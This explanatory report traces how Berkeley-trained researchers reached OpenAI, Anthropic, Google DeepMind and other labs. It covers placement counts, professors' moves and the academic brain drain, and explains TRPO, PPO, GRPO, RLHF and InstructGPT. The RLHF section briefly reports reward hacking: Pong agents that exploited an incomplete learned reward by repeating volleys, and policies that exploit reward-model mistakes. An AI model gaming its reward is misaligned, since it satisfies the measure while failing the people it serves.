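# UC Berkeley PhDs and faculty in OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier AI labs

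## How do Berkeley PhDs reach the frontier labs, and how many go?

Researchers who trained or taught at the University of California, Berkeley work throughout the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. A few of them helped found these companies. The usual examples of frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI and Meta compete with them. Their research falls roughly into two kinds. Capabilities work aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety work aims to keep them from causing harm. Safety work includes alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Many projects do some of both kinds of work.

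Reinforcement learning (RL) often comes up in the careers of Berkeley people. In RL, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, to increase the reward. A robot arm can learn to grasp a cup this way and a chatbot can learn to give better answers, which is partly why companies building chatbots wanted Berkeley's roboticists.

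Three groups at the university matter most. The largest is the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR), which has over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students in computer vision, language, robotics and machine learning, according to AIhub's *BAIR blog* page. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the second, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research centre whose students often belong to BAIR as well. The third is the theory group in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS), which studies algorithms and the limits of computation. Paul Christiano, later a central figure in alignment, took his doctorate there.

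Head counts show only how many people have Berkeley degrees, not which ideas were developed at Berkeley or what work its graduates did at companies years later.

### Counting the graduates

BAIR publishes a list of its graduating doctoral students that gives their advisers, their research and, for most of them, their next step. BAIR Blog's *2026 BAIR Graduate Showcase* (2026) lists 33 people, grouped as follows.

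| Next step | Graduates | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 4 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI (one each) |
| Smaller developer of large language models | 2 | Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral AI |
| Other company | 8 | Physical Intelligence (two), Waymo, Toyota Woven, Luma AI, Baseten, Hudson River Trading, one unnamed employer |
| Own startup | 3 | Yumi Health and two unnamed ventures |
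| Academia | 5 | Stanford (two), Princeton, UCLA, Chicago (combined with a post at Amazon) |
| Still looking | 10 | |
| Nothing given | 1 | |

Four of the 33, or 12 percent, name a frontier lab, and six do if Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral are counted. Excluding the eleven people without a next step raises the shares to 18 and 27 percent. A couple of the placements are judgment calls, but they don't affect the top row. For example, one graduate writes only of building collaborative AI systems and wanting "conspirators", which sounds like a startup.

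The final count for the class of 2026 will probably be higher than 4, because most of the ten graduates still looking want research scientist jobs, which frontier labs offer. If all ten joined frontier labs, along with the graduate who gave no plans and the one with an unnamed employer, the total would be 16 of 33, just under half. A follow-up in a year or so could show where the count falls between 4 and 16.

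Berkeley's split between industry and academia resembles the national one. Of the 22 graduates with a next step, 17 chose a company, counting their own startups, and five chose a university. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), cites national figures from Stanford's *AI Index Report*. In 2022, 70.7 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry and 20 percent into academia, compared with about 41 percent each in 2011. Most of the Berkeley graduates' industry jobs are not at frontier labs. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, took two of the 33, more than any frontier lab.

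Of the four who did go, Hanlin Zhu, who studied reasoning in language models, went to OpenAI, and Niklas Lauffer, who worked on AI safety and multi-agent RL, went to Google DeepMind. Both had Russell as an adviser. Lisa Dunlap, whose thesis was on auditing generative models, joined Anthropic. Xiuyu Li, who built coding agents, joined xAI. The entries give job titles without teams, and companies can assign people to work outside their research area, so we can't tell how many of the four work on safety and how many on capabilities.

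The showcase also leaves people out. A longer list, *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), covers Berkeley theses in circuits, power electronics and medical imaging as well as AI. It includes graduates missing from BAIR's 33, such as Julien Piet, who wrote on detecting the misuse of internet systems with AI. Graduates also change employers. Xinyun Chen, a Berkeley PhD listed in the directory LLM People, was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind before moving to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nearly half of OpenAI's hires in the past three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, and a list of first jobs would not show that a Berkeley graduate among them had joined OpenAI.

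A chart that circulated in 2026 ranks the universities where OpenAI's staff studied, using online professional profiles tracked by the firm workforce.ai. Briefly's *New ranking* reports that Stanford leads by a wide margin and Berkeley comes second, ahead of MIT and Carnegie Mellon, but notes that the data are "not a full picture" of the workforce.

The chart counts employees by where they went to school, whatever their subject or level of study, so it doesn't rank PhD programmes. An account manager with a Berkeley bachelor's degree in economics counts the same as a researcher with a Berkeley doctorate in machine learning, and OpenAI now has more than 4,000 employees, many of whom do no research. Berkeley also has about four times as many undergraduates as Stanford, so Stanford's lead would be even larger per graduate. Berkeley's second place supports the claim that many people at OpenAI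 have a Berkeley degree of some kind, but it doesn't show how many have a Berkeley PhD.

### The ways in

Cases are easier to find than numbers when it comes to how people get hired.

An adviser's contacts are the most traditional route, and people who know each other from a university lab tend to move together. Sometimes the adviser works at the same company. Kevin Black did a doctorate on robot learning under Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor, and went to Physical Intelligence, where Levine is also listed on the team. Physical Intelligence is not a frontier lab in the sense used here, but an adviser and students also worked together at OpenAI in its early days. The Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel worked there in 2016 and 2017 alongside Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, two of Abbeel's students. *The OpenAI mafia*, a survey of startups by former staff, recounts that the three then left to found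 the robotics company Covariant. Amazon hired all three in 2024, together with about a quarter of Covariant's employees.

Internships let a student and a company try each other out before either commits. Paul Zhou, who holds a Berkeley engineering fellowship, has been a research intern at Physical Intelligence since May 2025 and led the development of one of its training methods. Frontier labs also take interns. Charlie Snell, the only member of BAIR's class of 2026 who gave no next step, did influential work on test-time scaling (letting a model compute for longer on a hard question) as an intern at Google DeepMind. Such internships make it harder to tell whether an idea came from Berkeley or the company, since the student works on their own question with the company's computers.

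Some Berkeley PhDs join a lab as founders. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 while still finishing a Berkeley doctorate under Abbeel. This route is open to very few people and only at certain moments, but founders have far more influence than their numbers suggest because they choose the research programme and hire the early staff.

Schulman completed his degree, but others leave for the labs without one. Collin Burns, a Berkeley doctoral student who studied how to extract knowledge from a language model's internal activity, joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2023 before finishing. A list of graduates leaves out people like him, so the showcase also undercounts the Berkeley students who go to the labs, by an unknown amount.

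Professors can hold university and company posts at the same time, which is called dual affiliation, or they can take leave. Berkeley's best-known case of dual affiliation is Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who joined Facebook's AI lab in 2018. Malik spent most of the week at Facebook while still advising students at Berkeley, and told Axios for *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), "I feel like I have paid my dues to academia." Three of the 33 graduates in the 2026 showcase have Malik as an adviser. One of them, Haozhi Qi, is also starting out with a dual affiliation, combining a faculty job at Chicago with a research job at Amazon.

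### The quarrel over two masters

Some of the sharpest opposition to dual affiliation came from Malik's own department. In 2018 Ben Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley, with David Forsyth of the University of Illinois, published an essay called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued, according to Axios, that dual affiliation harms students and hobbles research and innovation. They objected specifically to a split Facebook was offering professors, in which the company could get 80 percent of their time, leaving one day a week for teaching, doctoral students, committees and other department work. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, worked on those terms.

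LeCun had defended dual affiliation that July in a post for Facebook (2018), comparing it to the way professors of medicine, law and business keep up a practice outside the university. He argued that dually affiliated researchers still teach and advise, publish regularly and set their own agendas. Facebook was also putting millions of dollars into the schools it hired from, which would free professors from some of their fundraising, and it was paying for more doctoral students, with places in its French programme rising from 15 to 40. LeCun told Fortune (2018) that the company placed its labs near universities because "you have to get the talent where it is". He responded to the charge of a brain drain in an interview with GeekWire, saying, "We are careful; we don't hire five people from the same university."

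Taking only one or two people per school protects the department from collapse, but it doesn't help a doctoral student whose own adviser is one of them. The money and computers help that student, possibly a lot, and a professor at a company also spends less time chasing grants, which Axios described as a huge drain on academics' time. The disagreement is over whether these resources help a student more than losing some of the adviser's time hurts, and neither side produced data on it. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed an even split of time instead of 80–20, and every critic Axios spoke to would have preferred that companies fund academic research directly.

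LeCun's other defence was that Facebook's lab published its work and tried not to be possessive about intellectual property, so a half-time professor could bring whatever they learned there back to campus. That was a reasonable description of Facebook in 2018, but it fits the frontier labs since then much less well. They keep most of what they know about training their best models secret, so a professor who spends four days a week at one can bring less of that work back to students.

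Before ChatGPT, many top corporate labs let established academics keep a part-time university post. It is unclear whether this has become rarer. According to Fortune (2025), some professors see no change, while others, including Bari of New York University, think it has declined as competition for talent has intensified.

### Professors on leave

The prominent moves in 2026 were leaves of absence, and Jelani Nelson's affected Berkeley most directly. Nelson, a theorist who works on algorithms for very large data sets, gave up the chair of the EECS department to join Anthropic's pretraining team. This is capabilities work, since pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. In *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*, a personal research report, ktwu01 objects to news stories that treat every such move as a resignation, and says Berkeley's notice calls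 this one an "industrial leave". The objection is fair in that Nelson keeps the professorship for now, but the department still has to find someone else to run it and to teach Nelson's courses.

Nelson is one of many professors who have joined AI companies. The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies alone, ifanr reports, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati joked that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become a meme among academics. Many of them can still return to their universities. The economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who joined Google, are on leave, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

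Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor who stayed at Berkeley, told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026 and that the knock-on effects were far more serious than most people realise. According to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, Zhang Yaqi's (张雅琦) Chinese summary of that report from July 2026, Gonzalez said that ideally a professor goes into industry, learns things that can't be learned elsewhere, and brings them back to the classroom. But Gonzalez expects that most colleagues now on leave will not come back, because anyone who has had a frontier lab's resources would find it very hard to return to a few graduate students with little equipment. Gonzalez is in a position to know about the labs' pull, because Dunlap, the graduate who went to Anthropic, was Gonzalez's student.

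Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's college of computing, worried instead about the effect on open-source AI. The labs that are hiring build closed models, which outsiders can use but can't download or study. If the best people all go there, she argued, Western countries will be weaker in open-source AI, where they have to compete with Chinese models.

The departures Zhang lists by name are from other universities. For example, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois went to Meta, and Rahul Jain of Southern California took leave for Google DeepMind. According to a June headline on the same site, Dawn Song, a well-known professor of computer security at Berkeley, is also joining Meta. With Nelson, that makes two prominent Berkeley departures in one year, which is enough to hurt a department but hardly proves that Berkeley is losing people faster than its rivals.

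### What the university loses

There is better evidence for the country as a whole on whether people come back. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research follows about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. It links academic publication records to Census employment data to show each person's papers, employer and pay together, as Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) explains. About 70 percent of those who moved to a company were still in industry five years later, by ifanr's account of the paper, and researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as those over 40. The 70 percent figure fits Gonzalez's pessimism well, but the study covers AI researchers in general and has no findings specific to Berkeley or to frontier labs.

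Pay is the obvious explanation. Over the period, annual pay for the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while pay for their counterparts at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from about $300,000 to about $1.5 million. These figures come from the extremes of the distribution, so they are a poor guide to what a new PhD can expect.

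Money may not be the main reason for everyone, though. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind to work on safety, cited the data, computing power and budget that research on frontier systems requires. According to ifanr, academic labs independently developed about 65 percent of large machine learning models in the early 2010s, but less than 10 percent in the 2020s. A professor who wants to study the strongest models from the inside therefore has to join a lab that builds them.

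Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, according to Education Research Report, which is what one would expect if their work is shifting from open science to proprietary products. At Berkeley, a tradition of open-source software is at stake. University labs there produced Spark and Ray, two open-source systems for spreading a computation over many machines, which companies throughout the industry use. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites both in its discussion of the "researcher exodus" and reports that 211 AI professors left American universities between 2004 and 2018. It argues that a field that loses its senior people and its hardware will still produce AI, but nobody outside a company will be able to examine or reproduce it. It also acknowledges that academia is still the leading source of the most highly cited AI research.

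Moves to the labs also hurt government. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Regulators, courts and legislatures have long turned to professors for advice from people with no stake in the outcome, but a professor on leave with stock options has a financial stake.

Hardly anyone thinks universities can compete with the labs by matching their salaries. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* advises universities to commit to public-interest work instead of trying. Its example is Apertus, a freely available language model that two Swiss universities built using a national supercomputing centre.

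## What did Schulman, Abbeel and their students contribute to AI capabilities?

John Schulman entered Berkeley's neuroscience PhD program with a physics degree from Caltech. New students in the program rotate through several labs, and his last rotation was in Pieter Abbeel's lab, which worked on helicopter control and towel-folding robots. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in an interview that this work soon took up all his time and that he asked to switch to electrical engineering and computer sciences.

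One of Schulman's early projects was getting a two-armed robot on wheels to tie knots, as a stand-in for surgical suturing. Each demonstration needed so much custom engineering that he doubted the methods would ever work for sophisticated tasks. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on lots of data, had recently greatly improved image recognition. He concluded that reinforcement learning was the way to bring deep learning to robots.

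OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Schulman joined as a co-founder because people there were willing to talk about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in basically every area) when such talk still seemed crazy. OpenAI's founding announcement also named two Berkeley roboticists, Abbeel and Sergey Levine, as advisers.

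### Keeping the steps small

Schulman's best-known work is on policy gradient methods, which train a neural network, called the policy, to choose actions. The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that situation. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In symbols, it follows the average of A × ∇log π(a|s), where A is the advantage, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that action more likely.

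The gradient shows which direction to change the policy in but not how far, and too large a step can ruin the policy. An image classifier can recover from too large a step because its training images stay the same, but a policy's training data comes from its own actions. If an update makes a robot fall over, most of the data it collects next will be from lying on the floor.

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), Schulman, Levine and three colleagues, all at Berkeley, limited how far the policy could move in one update. They measured the movement by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They first proved a lower bound on a new policy's true performance. The bound is an estimate of that performance, made with data from the old policy, minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between the two policies in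 any state. For the old policy, the bound equals true performance, so an update that raises the bound can't make performance worse.

This version would take steps too small to be practical. Its penalty coefficient is 4γ/(1−γ)² times the largest advantage, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With a typical γ of 0.99, that is almost 40,000 times the largest advantage. The practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a cap on the average KL divergence, set at 0.01 in the robot experiments. This removes the strict guarantee, but the policies still tended to improve steadily.

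Simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, using general-purpose networks and simple rewards. An older method with a fixed penalty failed to make the hopper or the walker move forward. TRPO did less well on Atari games, beating DeepMind's deep Q-learning on four of seven, with only one run per game, and losing all seven to a method that combined tree search with supervised training. Outside Berkeley, Sham Kakade and John Langford had already proved a similar theoretical bound in 2002 for a narrower class of policies.

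All of this needs a good estimate of the advantage. One option is to add up every reward that followed an action. This is right on average but very noisy, because it includes the luck of hundreds of later actions. Another is to train a second network, the value function V, to predict future reward from each state, and to check whether things went better than predicted over a single step:

δ = reward + γV(next state) − V(current state)

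This is much less noisy, but it is biased whenever V is wrong. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) blends the two by summing the δs of this step and all later ones, each multiplied by γλ once for every step into the future. With λ = 0 only the first δ counts, and with λ = 1 the sum equals the total discounted reward actually received minus V's prediction.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, all at Berkeley, used generalized advantage estimation to teach a simulated two-legged robot to run and to get up off the ground. The learning took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time. They acknowledged that the estimator's formula had appeared in earlier work, but claimed the more general analysis as their own.

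### PPO

TRPO was awkward to use because it required a relatively complicated optimisation at each update and didn't work with networks in which the policy and the value function share parameters. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) replaced it with PPO, which takes a few lines of code. All five listed OpenAI as their affiliation, but PPO grew out of the work on TRPO at Berkeley.

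PPO makes several passes over each batch of experience, which saves data, and it has to keep the policy from drifting too far from the one that collected the batch. It maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)

The ratio r is the probability the new policy gives an action divided by the probability the old one gave it, so r = 1.5 means the action has become 50 percent more likely. A is the advantage. The constant ε sets how far r can move from 1 before moving further brings no benefit. The "clip" function replaces any r outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

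If an action has A = 2 and r has reached 1.5, the unclipped value is 3 and the clipped value is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller value, 2.4, which stays the same if r rises to 1.6, so there is no incentive to raise r further. If A were −2 instead, the values would be −3 and −2.4. PPO would use −3, which still depends on r, so it would keep pushing the probability of this bad action back down.

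| r | A | rA | Clipped value | PPO uses | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | Lower the probability |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | Raise the probability |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

Clipping is looser than TRPO's cap. It removes the incentive to move r outside the range, but r can still leave it because an update meant to change the probability of one action also changes the probabilities of others.

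Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, which was below the random policy's score only because of one task, making a simulated "half cheetah" run.

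Schulman and his coauthors tested PPO on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO did best on 30 games and ACER, a more complicated algorithm, did best on 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER did best on 28 and PPO on 19. So PPO learned faster, but ACER more often performed better by the end. PPO probably became popular later more because of its simplicity and reliability than because of its scores.

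### What has replaced PPO in language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This let researchers train chatbots with an algorithm that had been tested on simulated cheetahs. The reward came from a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

PPO takes a lot of computing power at this scale. The value function is often another model about as large as the language model, as *SALT* (2026) explains, and it is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only when the whole answer is complete. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the value function in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward is the baseline. Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while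 the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and GRPO then rescales these scores by their spread. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes GRPO as a turning point for training models to reason.

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is zero. DAPO, a system from ByteDance, adjusts its sampling to avoid such groups and raises the upper clipping limit. Without the higher limit, and with ε = 0.2, the incentive to make a token more likely stops at 1.2 times its old probability, so a promising token with a 1 percent chance can rise only to about 1.2 percent in one round. According to *APPO* (2026), DAPO's changes address unstable training and "entropy collapse", in which the model stops producing varied answers.

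GSPO applies the ratio and the clip to whole answers instead of single tokens, while VAPO keeps a value function and is designed to train it better, according to *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clip, and *TROLL* (2025) returns to trust regions, the idea behind TRPO.

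So the ratio and the limit on each step have lasted better than the value function, which GAE requires. In an interview summarised by daily.dev, Schulman discussed why value functions are out of favour. However, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) still lists PPO as a popular choice in robotics, games and language models. The frontier labs are secretive, so it is harder to know what they use for their best models.

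### Schulman after PPO

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, changed what Schulman worked on. He told the podcast Talk RL that he was "blown away by how smart it was" and that the next problem was making such models useful. Researchers can program the reward for a simulated robot, but someone has to judge whether an answer to a question is good.

In 2021 Schulman co-wrote WebGPT, a paper about a language model that searched the web, clicked on links, quoted useful passages and then wrote an answer with citations. The team treated all of this as one long RL task. WebGPT was an early sign that language models could act as agents. Human raters might spend half an hour comparing two answers, and the training used only which one they preferred. The team also collected ratings for qualities such as coherence and accuracy, but got little benefit from them.

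Schulman then led the creation of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and co-led the company's post-training team from 2022 to 2024, according to a biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Post-training is everything done to a language model after pretraining. Schulman told Manke that he had joined a line of research started by Paul Christiano and OpenAI's safety team. Nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT before the release, because the stronger GPT-4 had already finished training. The few dozen friends and family members who had tried the chatbot liked it but didn't rave about it. Schulman thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made slightly less up.

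Most of ChatGPT's knowledge came from pretraining, and RL turned that knowledge into helpful answers. Pretraining, which produced the field's biggest gain in capabilities, came from outside the Berkeley line of RL research. Schulman recalls a mistaken intuition from OpenAI's early days that predicting the next word, as models do in pretraining, would never lead to intelligence because the important parts would be lost in noise. RL has become more important since ChatGPT, as labs have used it to train models to reason and act as agents.

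Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and worked there on alignment, including how to write better specifications of a model's behaviour. In 2025 he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, where he is chief scientist. The company sells Tinker, a service that lets researchers run their own post-training without managing the hardware. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the company within a year, Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

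In September 2026 Schulman discussed self-improving AI with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that each new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He added that a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive", because models still have poor judgement in places and can't check their own work well enough.

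Schulman nonetheless expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years and to surpass the top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer within three to four years, according to Zhang (张) in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the same conversation. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, another guest, gave five to ten years for both. Schulman thinks the last job left to people will be deciding what they want the models to do. He also worries that training with RL makes models write less varied fiction and keep reusing the same themes and characters' names.

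### Abbeel from Covariant to Amazon

Abbeel's time at OpenAI overlapped with the work on PPO. Schulman and colleagues thanked Abbeel's students Rocky Duan and Peter Chen for comments on the PPO paper, and modelled their test networks partly on a 2016 benchmark study by Duan, Chen, Schulman, Abbeel and Rein Houthooft. Abbeel, Chen, Duan and another Berkeley researcher, Tianhao Zhang, founded Covariant in 2017.

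Covariant built AI models that let warehouse robots see, reason about and handle objects. Amazon credits Covariant with the first commercial foundation model (one large model that serves many tasks) for robotics, though Amazon is not a neutral source. In the 2024 hiring deal, Amazon also got a non-exclusive licence to the models, and Covariant kept its customers. Investors had valued the startup at $625 million in 2023. The Decoder's *Amazon acqui-hires Covariant for foundational robotics models and key AI talent* called the deal effectively an acquisition because the founders left.

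In December 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put Abbeel in charge of frontier model research, the team that builds the company's base language model, while keeping him on robotics. Amazon's existing models, called Nova, had never led the field. In July 2026 the company cut jobs across its artificial general intelligence organisation and closed that group's San Francisco site, but GeekWire reported that Abbeel's lab would continue. A few days later, news came that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line, including its image and video generators, and moving resources to Abbeel's group for a single new flagship model (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*).

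On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model with about a trillion parameters, under the initials of Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research. Its weights are open for anyone to download, but the licence requires revenue sharing and restricts some uses. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, puts Ergo at about 38 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much bigger open model from China, in the low 40s. He calls Ergo the best American open model "in a while". The previous leader was Inkling 2 Small, from Schulman's Thinking Machines Lab. Abbeel led the team that made Amazon competitive in open models, though Ergo still trails the best closed ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the design is his.

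### Images and video

Abbeel's lab also contributed to image and video generation, through diffusion models. These models date from 2015, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), all at Berkeley, showed that they could make high-quality images. The three knew of no earlier demonstration of this. Their method adds random noise to a training image and teaches a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of 1,000 steps. Simplifying the training objective, so that it gave less weight to removing very faint noise, cut the FID score, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 13.51 to 3.17 on a standard set of small images. The method is now used for tasks including video, protein design and weather forecasting, as Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024)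 note in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*. Two later Berkeley PhDs, Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, who both studied under Alexei Efros, led the work on Sora, the video generator that OpenAI announced in February 2024. Sora combines diffusion with the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Peebles had developed that combination with Saining Xie during an internship at Meta, while still a Berkeley student. Brooks left for Google DeepMind later in 2024.

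## What did Christiano and other Berkeley researchers contribute to safety work in the labs?

Paul Christiano, whose research Schulman credits as the starting point for ChatGPT's training, finished a Berkeley doctorate in spring 2017 under the theorist Umesh Vazirani. His thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017), is about websites that learn from users who may be lying. If a marketplace recommends merchants with good reviews, for example, a dishonest merchant can pay for fake ones. The algorithm will then recommend that merchant, which meets its objective but harms honest customers. Sites look for clues such as the age of an account, but Christiano saw no reason to expect them to stay ahead of dishonest users.

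He designed algorithms that serve honest users almost as well as if they had known who the other honest users were and pooled their data. The extra loss per honest user is roughly √(kα), where k is the number of decisions each user makes and α is the fraction of users who cheat. If 1 percent of users cheat, an honest user's extra loss is about 1 unit over 100 decisions and about 10 units over 10,000, ignoring constants, so the extra loss per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The guarantee gets stronger if the site knows who is friends with whom, because honest people tend to have few dishonest friends.

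Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Christiano is best known for, came from a June 2017 paper by three researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, and three at DeepMind, not from this thesis. The thesis uses semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, while RLHF uses deep neural networks. Both are motivated by the concern that an algorithm can score well on its objective and still fail the people it is supposed to serve.

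### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward for scrambling an egg is hard to write down, but people can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such judgements into a reward. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and an ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. People then compare clips of the new behaviour, and the process repeats.

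The reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward. If the totals for the two clips are R1 and R2, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

With totals of 2 and 1, the model gives a 73 percent probability that the person will pick clip 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so 102 and 101 would give the same result. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the totals further apart. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the totals towards each other, almost three times as hard.

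People misclick, so the team assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. That lowers the 73 percent to 71 and caps every prediction at 95 percent, which limits the damage from one careless answer.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning (RL) with access to the true reward. Human answers were between about half as useful and just as useful as answers generated from the true reward, except on one task, where they were more useful. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat ordinary RL because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

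In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips one after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Nobody had to work out a formula for a good backflip. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result is little evidence of how well people outside the team could teach the same trick.

In one failure that matters for safety, the reward model captured only part of the goal when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

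Christiano and his colleagues wrote that their work on RLHF followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and others, and that their main contribution was making it work with deep RL on much harder tasks. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the introduction to a podcast interview, goes further and credits Christiano with inventing RLHF. Berkeley's clearest contribution to the experiments was TRPO, the algorithm from Schulman's doctoral years, which they used to train the simulated robots.

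### InstructGPT

OpenAI then moved the method from robots to text. Christiano's *Publications* page lists papers from 2019 to 2021 on fine-tuning language models with human preferences, including to summarise articles and whole books. ChatGPT's most direct precursor was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Schulman and Christiano both co-wrote the paper, although Christiano had left OpenAI by the time it came out.

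The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from these pairs with the same formula as in 2017.
3. PPO trained the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, on about 31,000 prompts. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model produced by the first stage, because a policy that pushes hard enough on a reward model will find its mistakes.

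Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

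So the small model was better at doing what people asked, though it didn't necessarily contain more knowledge than the large one. On some standard language tests, RLHF made the models worse until the team mixed some pretraining back in. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, and they agreed with each other around 73 percent of the time. In the paper, the team was careful to describe the result as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even for requests that might be harmful.

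InstructGPT's gains in usefulness are a large part of why people still argue over whether RLHF was a contribution to safety.

### Christiano after OpenAI

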